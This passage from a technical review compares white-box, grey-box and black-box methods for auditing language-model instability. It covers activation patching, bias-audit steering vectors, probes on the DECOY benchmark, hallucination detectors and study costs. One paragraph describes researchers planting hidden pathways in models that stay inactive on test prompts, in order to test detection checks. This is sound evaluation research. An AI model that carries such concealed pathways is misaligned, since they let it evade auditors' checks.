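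Hu and colleagues looked back at their earlier data and found a reason the average effect was weak. Some rewrites make a question easier for the model, and moving the activation back towards the original removes that benefit. The edit helped when the rewrite had lowered the margin and hurt when the rewrite had raised it, so the effects largely cancelled out.

They therefore adopted a new rule, selecting a component by its effect on failures alone. Using this rule, they chose the attention output of layer 54 before testing the edit on 250 new ReClor questions, which produced 27 failures. The edit repaired 13 of them, while 108 random edits, four for each failure, repaired none.

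Random edits of equal size never worked, which is strong evidence that the direction of the edit matters. The edit's general success rate is less certain. It repaired 13 of 27 failures, which would be compatible with a true repair rate of roughly 30 to 70 percent if the failures were independent, but they are not fully independent because they come from only 21 questions. The average effect over all rewrites was again indistinguishable from zero, so applying the edit everywhere would not make the model more reliable.

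### Ruling out the answer letter

The edit might work simply by pushing the model toward a particular letter. If the correct answer is D, the activation from the original run may carry a signal for D, and adding it would help even if it had nothing to do with the rewording. In a small check of 13 questions with reassigned letters, one result was consistent with this. The correct option had moved from D to B, but an edit from the old version made the model choose D again.

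Hu and colleagues used their test with four option orders to compare the edit with donors from other questions, some of which had the same correct letter as the tested question.

| Source of the edit | Repaired failures |
|---|---|
| The question's own original version | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Other questions with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Other questions with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
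| Random directions | 0 of 148 |

A signal for the letter may explain some of the repairs, but donors with the right letter were much less effective than the question's own original. These donors still did better than random directions, so random directions alone would have been too easy a comparison.

The 37 failures count a rewrite once for each order of the options in which it failed. Since 28 of the 32 rewrites failed in only one order, a rewrite does not seem to push the model in a direction that is harmful in every order. Hu and colleagues recalculated each edit from the original question with its options in the same order as the rewrite, so they have not shown that an edit calculated for one order would repair a failure in another.

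### How much of a rewrite's effect a patch captures

If editing a hidden state repairs an answer, that state influences the answer, but the rewrite may also act through other states. On 601 ReClor rewrites, Hu and colleagues compared the effect of rewriting the whole prompt with the effect of changing a single hidden state. They ran the original question and replaced its last-position state at layer 54 with the one from the rewrite.

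The full rewrite changed the margin by a mean absolute value of 1.15, and the patch by 0.90. The two effects differed by 0.39 on average, about a third of the full effect. Effects at different positions can interact and need not add up, so this difference does not imply that the patched state is responsible for the other two thirds.

A more accurate estimate of the patch's effect cannot close this gap, because the patch leaves the states at other positions unchanged. Hu and colleagues improved their estimate by following the gradient along the whole path between the two states, which cut the average error from 0.18 to 0.13.

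A successful patch, with good controls, therefore shows that a specific difference in an internal state can change the answer to that prompt. If the difference comes from a real rewrite, as it does here, it also plausibly contributes to the failure. Showing that it is the main reason would require the patch to reproduce most of the rewrite's effect across many prompts. Even a complete match would not show that the model could not make the same error in another way.

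### Auditing models with steering vectors

Cyberey and colleagues use steering to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race when they should not. They apply it to four simulated tasks, in which models decide whether to convict a defendant or impose the death penalty based on a single utterance, rate the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants, admit students to university, and answer medical exam questions.

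The gender vector comes from texts that express gender directly, through words such as "she", and indirectly, through stereotyped traits. The race vector comes from texts in African American and white mainstream dialects of English. Each vector is a difference between averages, weighted toward texts that the model strongly associates with one group.

For each test prompt, the method removes explicit mentions of the attribute or makes them neutral. It then edits the hidden states at one layer:

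h′ = h − cû + λv

Here *û* is the unit vector in the steering direction, and *c* is how far the state lies along that direction, compared with neutral texts. Subtracting *cû* gives every prompt the same neutral starting point. The vector *v* points the same way as *û*, but its length reflects the range of gender or race signals the model shows on a separate set of texts. Values of *λ* from −1 to 1 are meant to cover this range.

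The researchers run each prompt at 11 values of *λ* and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score. If the predicted chance of bad credit is 36 percent at *λ* = −1 (masculine), 33 percent at 0 and 30 percent at 1 (feminine), the score is −3 percentage points. A score near zero suggests the concept has little effect, although the line could also be flat because the outputs rise and then fall.

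### Steering compared with text edits

The usual black-box audit changes the word "male" to "female" in the prompt and compares the decisions. In credit scoring, steering often indicated a much larger effect than this audit did. The table shows the results in percentage points, where a negative value means the model predicts bad credit less often for women.

| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
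|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, trained on finance | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The steering score is the change per unit of *λ*, while the other columns compare two groups, so the scales differ. The full range from masculine to feminine is two units, and doubling the steering scores to account for this would make the contrast with explicit gender even larger.

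The last column shows Cyberey and colleagues' most important validity check, in which they removed the stated gender and inserted first names instead. With names used almost entirely for one gender, the text-based results moved towards the steering results, and for the finance model the sign changed to match. So ordinary prompts can produce a disparity that the usual audit misses. However, the match depends on the choice of names. When the test also included slightly less gendered names, Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Names can also suggest age or ethnicity, which might affect the predictions.

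With steering, most models had bias scores below 1 percentage point on the admissions and medical tasks, in line with the text-based audit. This makes it less likely that steering simply changes every decision it is applied to. Cyberey and colleagues compare their vectors with text edits and with vectors from a second dataset, but random vectors of the same length would have tested this more directly.

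The second set of vectors usually gave scores with the same sign as the first, but not always of similar size. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the first race vector gave a conviction score of 19.66 and the second gave 4.62. The gap may be due to the two vectors coming from different layers. Still, an auditor who used only one of them could have badly misjudged the strength of the effect.

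In the courtroom task, steering towards the Black racial concept raised conviction rates in all four models, but stating in the prompt that the speaker was Black, instead of white, lowered them in all four, by 6 to 15 percentage points. The experiment does not show why the results conflict. A model might have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race explicitly but still respond to subtler signals, or the vector might capture something about dialect that has little to do with how the model treats race.

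### Whether real prompts produce steered states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under assumptions they consider practical, almost surely no text prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates. They therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could cause the same behaviour.

The proof concerns only exact reproduction. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, while a steering vector can have any length and direction, so an exact match would be very unlikely. A prompt could still produce a state close enough to have the same effect, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

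Cyberey and colleagues' scaling addresses part of the problem by keeping the push within a range that real texts produce. But those texts are not loan applications, and a state can have an ordinary value in every dimension and still be an unusual combination of values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In real models, they found that several common interventions, including edits along a difference between averages, moved states away from the natural distribution.

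Editing a model's internal state can produce a state that does not occur on real text. The difference can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text, the edit can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen tested how well researchers can detect this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but interventions could activate them. On a pronoun task, the distance between an edited state and the nearest natural one was worse than guessing at identifying which successes relied on a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.44 for the pathways that were easiest to detect by other means.

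In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons behaving outside their natural range. This is reassuring for ordinary patching and for edits along a difference between averages, but the tasks were simple grammatical ones. The check also detected only 2.6 percent of cases, at most, when the planted pathways kept every neuron within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural.

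Another response is to keep the edited states close to natural ones. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, which can take them outside the region that real prompts occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead fits a curved surface to natural activations and steers along it. This reduces the problem if the surface is accurate, but an edited state on the surface may still not match the rest of the prompt.

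### Whether steering moves only one concept

A gender vector could also change how a model represents income, occupation or credit history. Cyberey and colleagues test this with the first-order Sobol' index, which measures how much of the variation in a model's output depends on one input variable *x_i* alone:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

The numerator is the variance of the average output *y* across the values of *x_i*. In Llama 3.1 8B, credit history had an index of 0.33, so it accounted for about a third of the variance in predicted credit risk. If steering disturbed the model's use of credit history, the index should change.

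Steering changed the index by at most 0.01 for the five most influential variables in each model, compared with 0.02 for stating the applicant's gender and 0.07 for adding a name. The effect of steering was less isolated on the admissions task, where Ministral's index for an applicant's grades fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59, a larger change than adding names caused.

The test covers only variables in the applicant's profile, so it would not detect a shift in an unlisted trait, such as how caring or cautious the applicant seems. The texts used to build the gender vector deliberately include stereotyped traits, so the vector may well encode some of them. For an audit this is partly intended, because a lender's model could discriminate through stereotypes as well as through gender itself. But it means the score measures sensitivity to a mix of associations, and a different set of texts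 could produce a different mix.

Steering therefore shows that a decision can depend on the steered direction, which helps find problems that a word swap would miss. It becomes evidence of natural instability when real prompts that differ in the same concept also change the decision. The test with names provides this support for the credit-scoring results. In the courtroom experiment, naming the speaker's race moved the verdicts the opposite way from steering, so those results lack this support.

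## Studies that run both kinds of method on the same prompts

Reading a model's internal state is worth the trouble only if it reveals something easier methods miss. Researchers can test this by applying black-box, grey-box and white-box methods to the same prompts and scoring them against the same outcome. The choice of outcome can favour one kind of method. If the outcome is a change in token probabilities, for example, methods that use those probabilities have an advantage over methods that compare text.

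### The DECOY benchmark

Mishra and colleagues built DECOY, the set of physics problems that includes the torque example. It contains 155 families of four prompts each. Only one detail varies within a family, and a symbolic solver certifies that it cannot change the correct answer. There are three types of family:

- 35 families add an irrelevant quantity, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy.
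- 105 families add a distractor in the same units as the answer, such as the wrench's torque.
- 15 families state one quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW.

The researchers use teacher forcing to find the log-probability of the correct answer *y* under each prompt. They treat the first prompt, *x₁*, as the reference and calculate the largest fall among the other three:

S = max_j [log P(y | x₁) − log P(y | x_j)]

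A family counts as sensitive if *S* is at least 0.5 nats, meaning some other version makes the right answer at least 1.65 times less likely. The researchers fixed this threshold before they trained any probe. In the kinetic-energy question, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules for all four floor areas. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest, so the family is sensitive.

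Of the 140 families in the main test, Qwen was sensitive on 70 (50.0 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B on 32 (22.9 percent). Both were sensitive on 25. Mishra and colleagues conclude from this limited overlap that sensitivity depends on the pairing of model and problem. However, we would expect an overlap of 16 if the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, so some problems evidently cause trouble for both.

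The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the threshold, because Qwen's median *S* was 0.531. The label also depends on which prompt comes first. If the four log-probabilities are −3, −5, −3 and −3, *S* is 2 and the family counts as sensitive. If the −5 comes first, *S* is −2 and the family counts as stable, although the model responds to the detail just as strongly.

Changing the units can also make a question harder, because a model can copy "200 W" from the prompt but has to convert "0.2 kW". All five families with changed units in the main test were sensitive, with an average *S* of 9.0 nats. The average was 1.3 nats for distractors in the same units and 0.5 nats for irrelevant quantities.

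### Predictors on the same problems

Mishra and colleagues then compared ways of predicting which of 135 families Qwen is sensitive on. It is sensitive on 70 of them. They trained the hidden-state probe on 134 families, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every family.

| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for correct answers | Hidden states | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity, four prompts averaged | Hidden states | 0.760 |
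| Probe for sensitivity, one prompt | Hidden states | 0.747 |
| Fitted token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Two-query check | Replies to two versions | 0.668 |
| Prompt classifier | Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Reasoning classifier | Words in the written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Self-consistency | Repeated replies | 0.537 |
| AI judge | Another model's opinion | 0.480 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. "Fitted" means that a classifier learned to predict sensitivity from the entropy, using the same sensitivity labels. The two-query check compares the replies to two versions of the problem.

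The low scores for text-based methods don't show that they are bad at detecting unstable text. In the torque family, a text comparison would correctly show no change in Llama's replies, but the benchmark would count this as a miss. To find out which method best predicts changes users can see, researchers would have to score every method against whether the answers changed.

The probe that scored 0.760 also had the advantage of averaging hidden states from all four versions of a problem. Anyone who can run all four versions and knows the right answer could calculate *S* directly. The one-prompt probe is a fairer comparison with token entropy, which also needs only one pass through the model. Both probe scores come from the best-scoring layer in a search, so they are probably somewhat too high.

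### Is the probe better than entropy?

The four-prompt probe scored 0.033 higher than fitted entropy. To find out whether chance could explain this gap, Mishra and colleagues used a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 135 families at random from the 135 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the AUROC of both predictors on this sample.
3. Subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

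Using the same sample for both predictors matters because some samples are easier than others. Suppose the probe and entropy score 0.80 and 0.78 on an easy sample, and 0.70 and 0.69 on a hard one. Each score varies by about 0.10, but the difference between them varies by only 0.01. Separate intervals for the two predictors would not show how consistent that difference is.

The interval for the real difference was −0.074 to +0.141, so the data are compatible with anything from entropy being better by 0.07 to the probe being better by 0.14. The probe scored higher in 72 percent of the samples, which is weak evidence in its favour. The result doesn't show that the two are equally good, since the interval includes a difference of 0.10, which would matter in practice. Intervals of this kind shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a gap of 0.033 would need around 1,400 families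 before the interval excluded zero.

Two other measures don't settle the question, because they favor different methods. The probe had the better Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). It scored 0.204 and entropy scored 0.214, while giving every family the same 52 percent chance of being sensitive would score 0.25. But with thresholds set to flag 10 percent of stable families, the probe missed 71 percent of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64 percent, so neither would detect sensitive families reliably.

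A more direct way to measure what internal access contributes is to add hidden states to a predictor that already uses everything else. Mishra and colleagues added them to a model with nine features, including entropy and prompt length. Its AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, with an interval for the gain of −0.001 to +0.137. However, the nine-feature model was too weak a baseline, because entropy alone had scored 0.727, and the gain over that was only 0.045.

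### What the probe may have learned

The probe trained to predict correct answers predicted sensitivity as well as the probe trained to predict sensitivity, so problem difficulty is an obvious explanation for part of the result. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the sensitivity probe still reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that correctness could explain.

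The probe may also recognise the type of problem. Mishra and colleagues tested a fixed version on 15 families that they built after training it, and it scored 0.820. Five families had same-unit distractors, and two of these were sensitive. The other ten had changed units, and eight of these were sensitive. Pairing each sensitive family with each stable one gives 50 pairs. The reported scores imply that the probe correctly ranked 26 of the 28 pairs that mixed the two types, but only 15 of the 22 pairs within a type. Ranking every changed-unit family above every distractor family would have got 24 of the 28 mixed pairs right.

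A probe trained on irrelevant quantities scored 0.451 on same-unit distractors, and one trained on the distractors scored 0.511 on irrelevant quantities, both close to guessing. The probe's 0.750 on held-out physics domains is no better evidence of transfer, because the same test averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels should normally give about 0.5, so this suggests that the test can produce good scores without any real signal.

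### Removing the heads behind the effect

Mishra and colleagues ran several more controls on the experiment in which they switched off four attention heads in Qwen. All 20 families in that experiment had a same-unit distractor with a strong effect. Recovery is the share of *S* that an edit removes.

| Edit | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Switch off four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Switch off head 11 alone in layer 16 | 1.848 |
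| Make the same edit in another layer | 0.374 |
| Insert activations from a stable family with a distractor | 0.590 |
| Insert activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Insert activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |
| Add random disturbances of equal size | 0.021 |

Accuracy on 40 other families rose only slightly, from 70.0 to 71.3 percent, so switching off the heads did not damage the model's performance in general. The controls are good evidence that head 11 carries much of the distractor's influence in these problems.

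But Qwen was still sensitive to the distractor after the heads were removed. If *S* starts at 4 nats, a recovery of 1.87 leaves it at −3.48. The log-probability of the right answer is then at least 3.48 nats higher under every other version than under the first, whereas an ideal solver would show no difference. Such a family is labeled stable only because rises in probability don't count against it.

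The same four heads also mattered in five families with irrelevant quantities, but in only one of five with changed units. Recovery was only 0.086 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In Llama it was 1.748, but the interval ran from −3.461 to +6.653, which is too wide for the test to detect much. Dividing by *S* makes recovery erratic when *S* is small, and the researchers recommend repeating the test on Llama problems with large drops.

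### When the internal reading and the output disagree

An internal measurement and the output can indicate different answers on a single prompt. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.2 3B was asked to count repeated tokens under five wordings of the instruction, where the correct count was 10. The experiment also converted the hidden state entering layer 26 into token scores, as though it were the final state, to see which number scored highest.

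| Wording | Leading number before layer 26 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| How many | 10 | 10 |
| Tally | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 |

For the original wording, the internal reading was right but the output was wrong, and the reverse was true for the "tally" wording. An auditor who relied on the reading would have misjudged both outputs. Two hidden states with the same leading number can differ in other ways that affect later layers, so the reading is only a partial summary of what the model has computed.

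### Framing in mental-health conversations

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) combined text comparisons, probes and steering in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They wrote 653 groups of prompts about ambiguous emotional concerns, each in a base version and five framings, and gave them to seven open models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They then sorted the replies by whether the model offered restrained support or read more into the user's situation.

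Some of the framings change the request. In the printed example, the base version comes from someone who has been feeling "emotionally unsettled". The documentation version begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty", which sounds like a clinical note, and another version adds a worry about relationships and daily life. A more interpretive reply to either could be a sensible response to the new text, so these results are weaker evidence of instability than a change on DECOY would be.

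The paper reports that the documentation framing produced the highest rates of interpretive replies, but then describes its rates as "lower" when presenting the statistical test. "Lower" is almost certainly a mistake, because the test gives this framing a coefficient of +1.81 relative to the base version, which multiplies the odds of an interpretive reply by about six.

The size of the effect is less clear. For Gemma-9B under the documentation framing, the main text gives a rate of 0.63, while the appendix gives 0.96, compared with 0.35 for the base version. The 0.63 may be the increase over the base version, since the accompanying figure's caption refers to changes, but the appendix rates differ by 0.61, not 0.63.

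Bedoui and colleagues trained probes on five of the six conditions and tested them on the sixth. The probes' balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, was about 0.72 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.89 to 0.94, but it seems to have had an easier test, because the paper describes holding out a whole condition only for the probes. A fair comparison would test both on an unseen condition. Without that comparison, the probes' success does not show that they detect more than wording.

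The probes also use hidden states from the last token of the reply. By then the model has written the text that determines the label, so a probe may just detect diagnostic language in that text. The word classifier uses only the prompt, so a classifier trained on the replies would be a better baseline. Hidden states from the end of the prompt, as used on DECOY, would show whether the model's behaviour can be predicted before it replies.

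The researchers also steered the models away from interpretive replies, using a vector computed from the difference between interpretive and restrained replies. Moderate steering reduced interpretive replies in several models, most clearly in Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, but stronger steering partly reversed the effect. They used only 50 prompts per model, so a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points. Because the vector was computed from differences between replies, not between framings, the experiment suggests that the vector affects the style of a reply, but not that framing acts through it.

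### Semantic entropy and its probes

Many comparisons between internal and external methods concern hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Hallucination is related to instability but different from it, because a model can repeat the same false answer every time.

Semantic entropy connects the two by using disagreement between repeated replies as a warning of error. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe how to calculate it:

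1. Sample several replies to a question, typically ten.
2. Group replies that have the same meaning. A language model places two replies together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Suppose that of ten replies, four are "Paris", four are "It's Paris" and two are "Lyon". Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.05. Grouping the replies by meaning gives shares of 80 and 20 percent, which lowers the entropy to 0.50. This version of the measure is black-box, but it requires five to ten times as much computation as a single reply.

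A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single reply. Kossen and colleagues trained such probes to tell questions with high semantic entropy from those with low, and obtained AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. The probes worked almost as well on hidden states from before the reply. This is direct evidence that the hidden states from one pass through a model can predict how much its repeated answers will vary.

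Kossen and colleagues suspect that a probe could score well on one dataset, BioASQ, just by recognising yes-or-no questions. The dataset contains many of these questions, which allow fewer different answers.

The probes detected errors almost as well as semantic entropy. On unfamiliar tasks, they scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model, than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds of probe performed about equally on familiar tasks.

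Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, obtained much worse results for semantic entropy probes. On HaluBench, where models write their own answers, these probes scored near chance, while the best probes trained on correctness labels reached 0.91. The latter were also trained on HaluBench data, so this does not test them on an unfamiliar task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors based on internal states outside their training data and found that they performed close to chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to source documents, all 22 methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

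### Changes from layer to layer

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues use internal states without training a probe. For each token, they calculate the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the last layer's, then find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. They treat small fluctuations before the bend and a steep rise after it as signs of confidence.

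The method's AUROC was 2 to 9 points higher than that of semantic entropy in all 24 combinations of model and question-answering dataset. For Qwen 7B, it cut the running time on two datasets from about 25 hours to one. Avoiding repeated sampling accounts for only a factor of about five, and the rest is due to other processing in the baseline's software.

These results need confirmation. The tables give no intervals, and the baselines do not include a trained probe or reply length. The method's two parts also achieve surprisingly little separately. For Qwen 7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, they scored 0.511 and 0.474 alone but 0.767 together. The combined score had almost no correlation with semantic entropy, which suggests that using these two measures together might detect more errors than either alone.

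### Language errors and image errors

White-box methods may be better at detecting some errors than others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared seven methods for detecting objects that a model mentions in a caption but are missing from the image. Five used hidden states or attention. The other two used token probabilities, which the paper calls black-box and this report calls grey-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes token probabilities as white-box, so claims that one kind of access works better than another need to be checked against each paper's definitions.

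Chen and colleagues separated the sources of error by replacing each image with a blank grey one and keeping the caption. If the model still predicted the missing object, they classed the error as language-based, because the grey image could not have suggested the object. They classed the remaining errors as image-sensitive.

For language-based errors on LLaVA-1.5-13B, every white-box method beat both grey-box methods by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC, which gives more weight than AUROC to finding rare errors. For image-sensitive errors, the grey-box methods matched the best white-box method and beat some of the others by up to 0.11.

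Part of the white-box advantage came from word position. Models tend to mention prominent objects first and make more mistakes later in a caption, so a word's position already helps predict whether it is wrong. Across six models, position alone had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best white-box method. When the researchers asked LLaVA to describe the smallest objects first, the performance of two attention-based methods fell close to chance.

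Combining methods worked best. Token position and the five white-box methods together had an AUPRC of 0.66 on LLaVA, and adding the two grey-box methods raised it to 0.71. So although token probabilities were weaker on their own, they contained information that those white-box methods missed.

### The baseline a white-box method has to beat

The right baseline depends on whether a method runs before or after the model replies. A method that predicts instability before the reply should beat fitted token entropy from the same pass, in a paired test on the same prompts. If it uses hidden states from a finished reply, it should also beat methods that read that reply.

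Fitting the baseline matters because an unfitted one can score badly just by ranking outputs in the wrong direction. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) compared trained probes with raw token entropy, which had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.51 on four datasets. An AUROC of 0.31 means the ranking was mostly backwards. Reversing it would give 0.69, and a fitted baseline could have learned to do that from the training data.

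A detector can also infer the label from the text alone. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval, a set of right and hallucinated answers. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.98 on HaluEval with a measure of word similarity that uses no model internals. On TruthfulQA, their measure scored only 0.69, while the probes scored 0.904 to 0.925, so superficial differences in wording explain less of the probes' performance there. Reply length is another simple baseline, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that it often matches or beats more sophisticated detectors.

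A probe that beats all of these may still not need the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gave finished answers to a different model and trained probes on that model's hidden states. The probes detected unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone. An auditor could use this method on a commercial model that returns only text, so a detector that requires the original model's weights should have to outperform it.

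## Cost, access and transfer between models

Whether a method is worth using also depends on how much money and time it takes and who can get the access it requires. Two budgets, one for text and one for activations, show where the money and time go.

### A text budget

A study that asked 20 models 500 questions, with 10 versions of each question, and ran every version five times to measure the noise floor would need 500,000 calls. At 300 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call, it would use 150 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

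The table applies the autumn 2026 prices in OpenAI and Anthropic's *Pricing* to all 500,000 calls. Both companies charge half price for batch requests, which don't need an immediate reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* confirms the discount for that model.

| Model whose rate applies | Price per million tokens, input / output | All calls | As batch requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $6,500 | $3,250 |
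| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $5,200 | $2,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,600 | $1,300 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,300 | $650 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $65 | $32.50 |

A study of 20 different models would pay a mix of these rates, but its cost would depend even more on how much the models write. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning to each reply, billed as output, would raise the cost at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate from $6,500 to $56,500. Grading every reply with a judge would add another 500,000 calls. At 600 input and 10 output tokens per call, the grading would cost between about $33 and $3,250 at the standard rates in the table.

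### An activation budget

The hidden states for one token position in Qwen2.5-7B take up 28 layers × 3,584 numbers per layer × 2 bytes per number = 200,704 bytes, or about 0.2 MB. Saving them for only the last position of each of the 5,000 prompts (500 questions in 10 versions) takes about 1 GB. Saving them for all 300 positions in each prompt takes about 300 GB. The text of all 500,000 replies would need only about 0.4 GB, at four bytes per token.

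Reading these activations requires little computing. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 4.6 trillion for 7.6 billion weights and 300 tokens. A graphics processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish the 5,000 passes in about two minutes.

Patching takes far more compute because each edit needs its own pass. The model has 28 attention heads in each layer, or 784 in total. Patching each head for all 4,500 pairs of an original and a rewrite takes about 3.5 million passes, or 22 hours on the same processor. Repeating this at each of the 300 positions would take about nine months. The number of masked inputs required for IPS grows faster still, doubling with every extra word. Researchers can avoid most of the computation by sampling, since patching each head once for 100 pairs takes about half an hour.

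These times assume efficient software, and adapting that software is often the larger expense. For each new architecture, someone has to find where to read and edit the activations, choose layers and positions, and build controls. Assuming, for illustration, that this takes 80 hours at $75 an hour, it costs $6,000 per architecture, nearly as much as the whole text study at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate. If 20 models each needed this much work, the total would be $120,000.

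### Set-up cost and the cost of later prompts

A trained probe is expensive to build but cheap to run, while repeated sampling needs almost no set-up but costs more for every prompt. If *F* is the probe's set-up cost, and *s* and *p* are the extra costs of sampling and of the probe for each later prompt, the probe becomes cheaper after

N = F / (s − p)

prompts. Suppose the training labels come from 10 replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and a reply costs 0.26 cents, as it would at GPT-6 Sol's standard rate. The labels then cost $130, and $6,000 of staff time brings *F* to $6,130. Sampling ten replies instead of one adds 2.34 cents per prompt. The probe adds almost nothing, because it reads a hidden state that the model computes anyway. It becomes cheaper after about 262,000 prompts.

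A researcher with a 5,000-prompt benchmark should therefore sample rather than set up a probe, but a company that answers a million prompts a day would recover the probe's set-up cost within hours. If the software and staff were already in place, the probe would pay for itself after about 5,600 prompts. The calculation assumes that the two methods are equally accurate, so a less accurate probe could still be poor value.

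A method can use little computation per prompt without access to the model's internals. Wilson and Akrout detect hallucinations from a single reply by passing its text through a separate embedding model, which turns each token into a vector. They fit one set of equations to predict the next vector in factual replies and another to do so in hallucinated ones. They classify a new reply as hallucinated if the second set predicts it better than the first by a large enough margin. Fitting the equations requires labelled replies, and their test on HaluEval used 2,000 entries for this. For each accuracy measure they reported, they chose the threshold that gave the best value, so those values are somewhat optimistic.

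### Estimating sensitivity from fewer calls

A researcher can also save money by leaving most combinations of question and prompt untested. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce PromptEval, which estimates a model's accuracy under each of many templates from a small share of the answers. In its simplest version, the chance of a right answer to question *j* under template *i* is

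P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

where *θ_i* measures how helpful the template is and *β_j* how hard the question is. The method has three steps:

1. Collect a limited number of answers, spread evenly over templates and questions.
2. Find the values of *θ* and *β* that best fit these answers.
3. For each template, combine the observed results with the predicted chances for the questions it never received.

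More elaborate versions predict *θ* from the template's text, so that results for one template help to estimate similar ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on data for which they already had every model answer. On MMLU, with 15 open models and 100 templates, they could estimate the median template's accuracy well from 200 answers, less than 1 percent of the total. The accuracy of the best and worst templates was harder to estimate. They estimated that accurate results require two to four times as many calls as testing a single template. With 500 questions and 100 templates, the method would take 1,000 to 2,000 calls, compared with 50,000 to test every template in full.

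*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses only the number of right answers under each template. It assumes that the templates' accuracies come from a mixture of Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, and fits the mixture to the counts. With 300 observed answers on MMLU, the average error in the estimated distribution was 3.68 percentage points, compared with 8.53 points for the simplest version of PromptEval. The version of PromptEval that uses the templates' text was more accurate than the mixture on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU with larger samples.

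An error of 3.68 points is still large for measuring prompt sensitivity. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically about 10 points within an MMLU subject. If the templates' scores were spread evenly over that range, assigning every template the true average score would give an error of only 2.5 points. A sample of 300 answers may be enough to estimate roughly how well a model performs, but not how much its scores differ between templates.

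The simplest PromptEval formula assumes that a helpful template improves the odds by the same factor for every question. Sadrieh's interaction fraction of 0.54 suggests that this assumption often fails, because different templates suit different questions. Both methods estimate only how accuracy varies, so they miss changes in individual answers that cancel out.

Tironi and colleagues also apply their mixture to repeated runs. Suppose a researcher has five runs per question and wants to estimate the chance that 60 runs would all be correct. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on a question will often get all five right. Using the observed rate of 100 percent would then give a 100 percent chance of 60 successes, although the true chance is about 0.2 percent. The mixture corrects for this by using the other questions to estimate how common a perfect success rate is.

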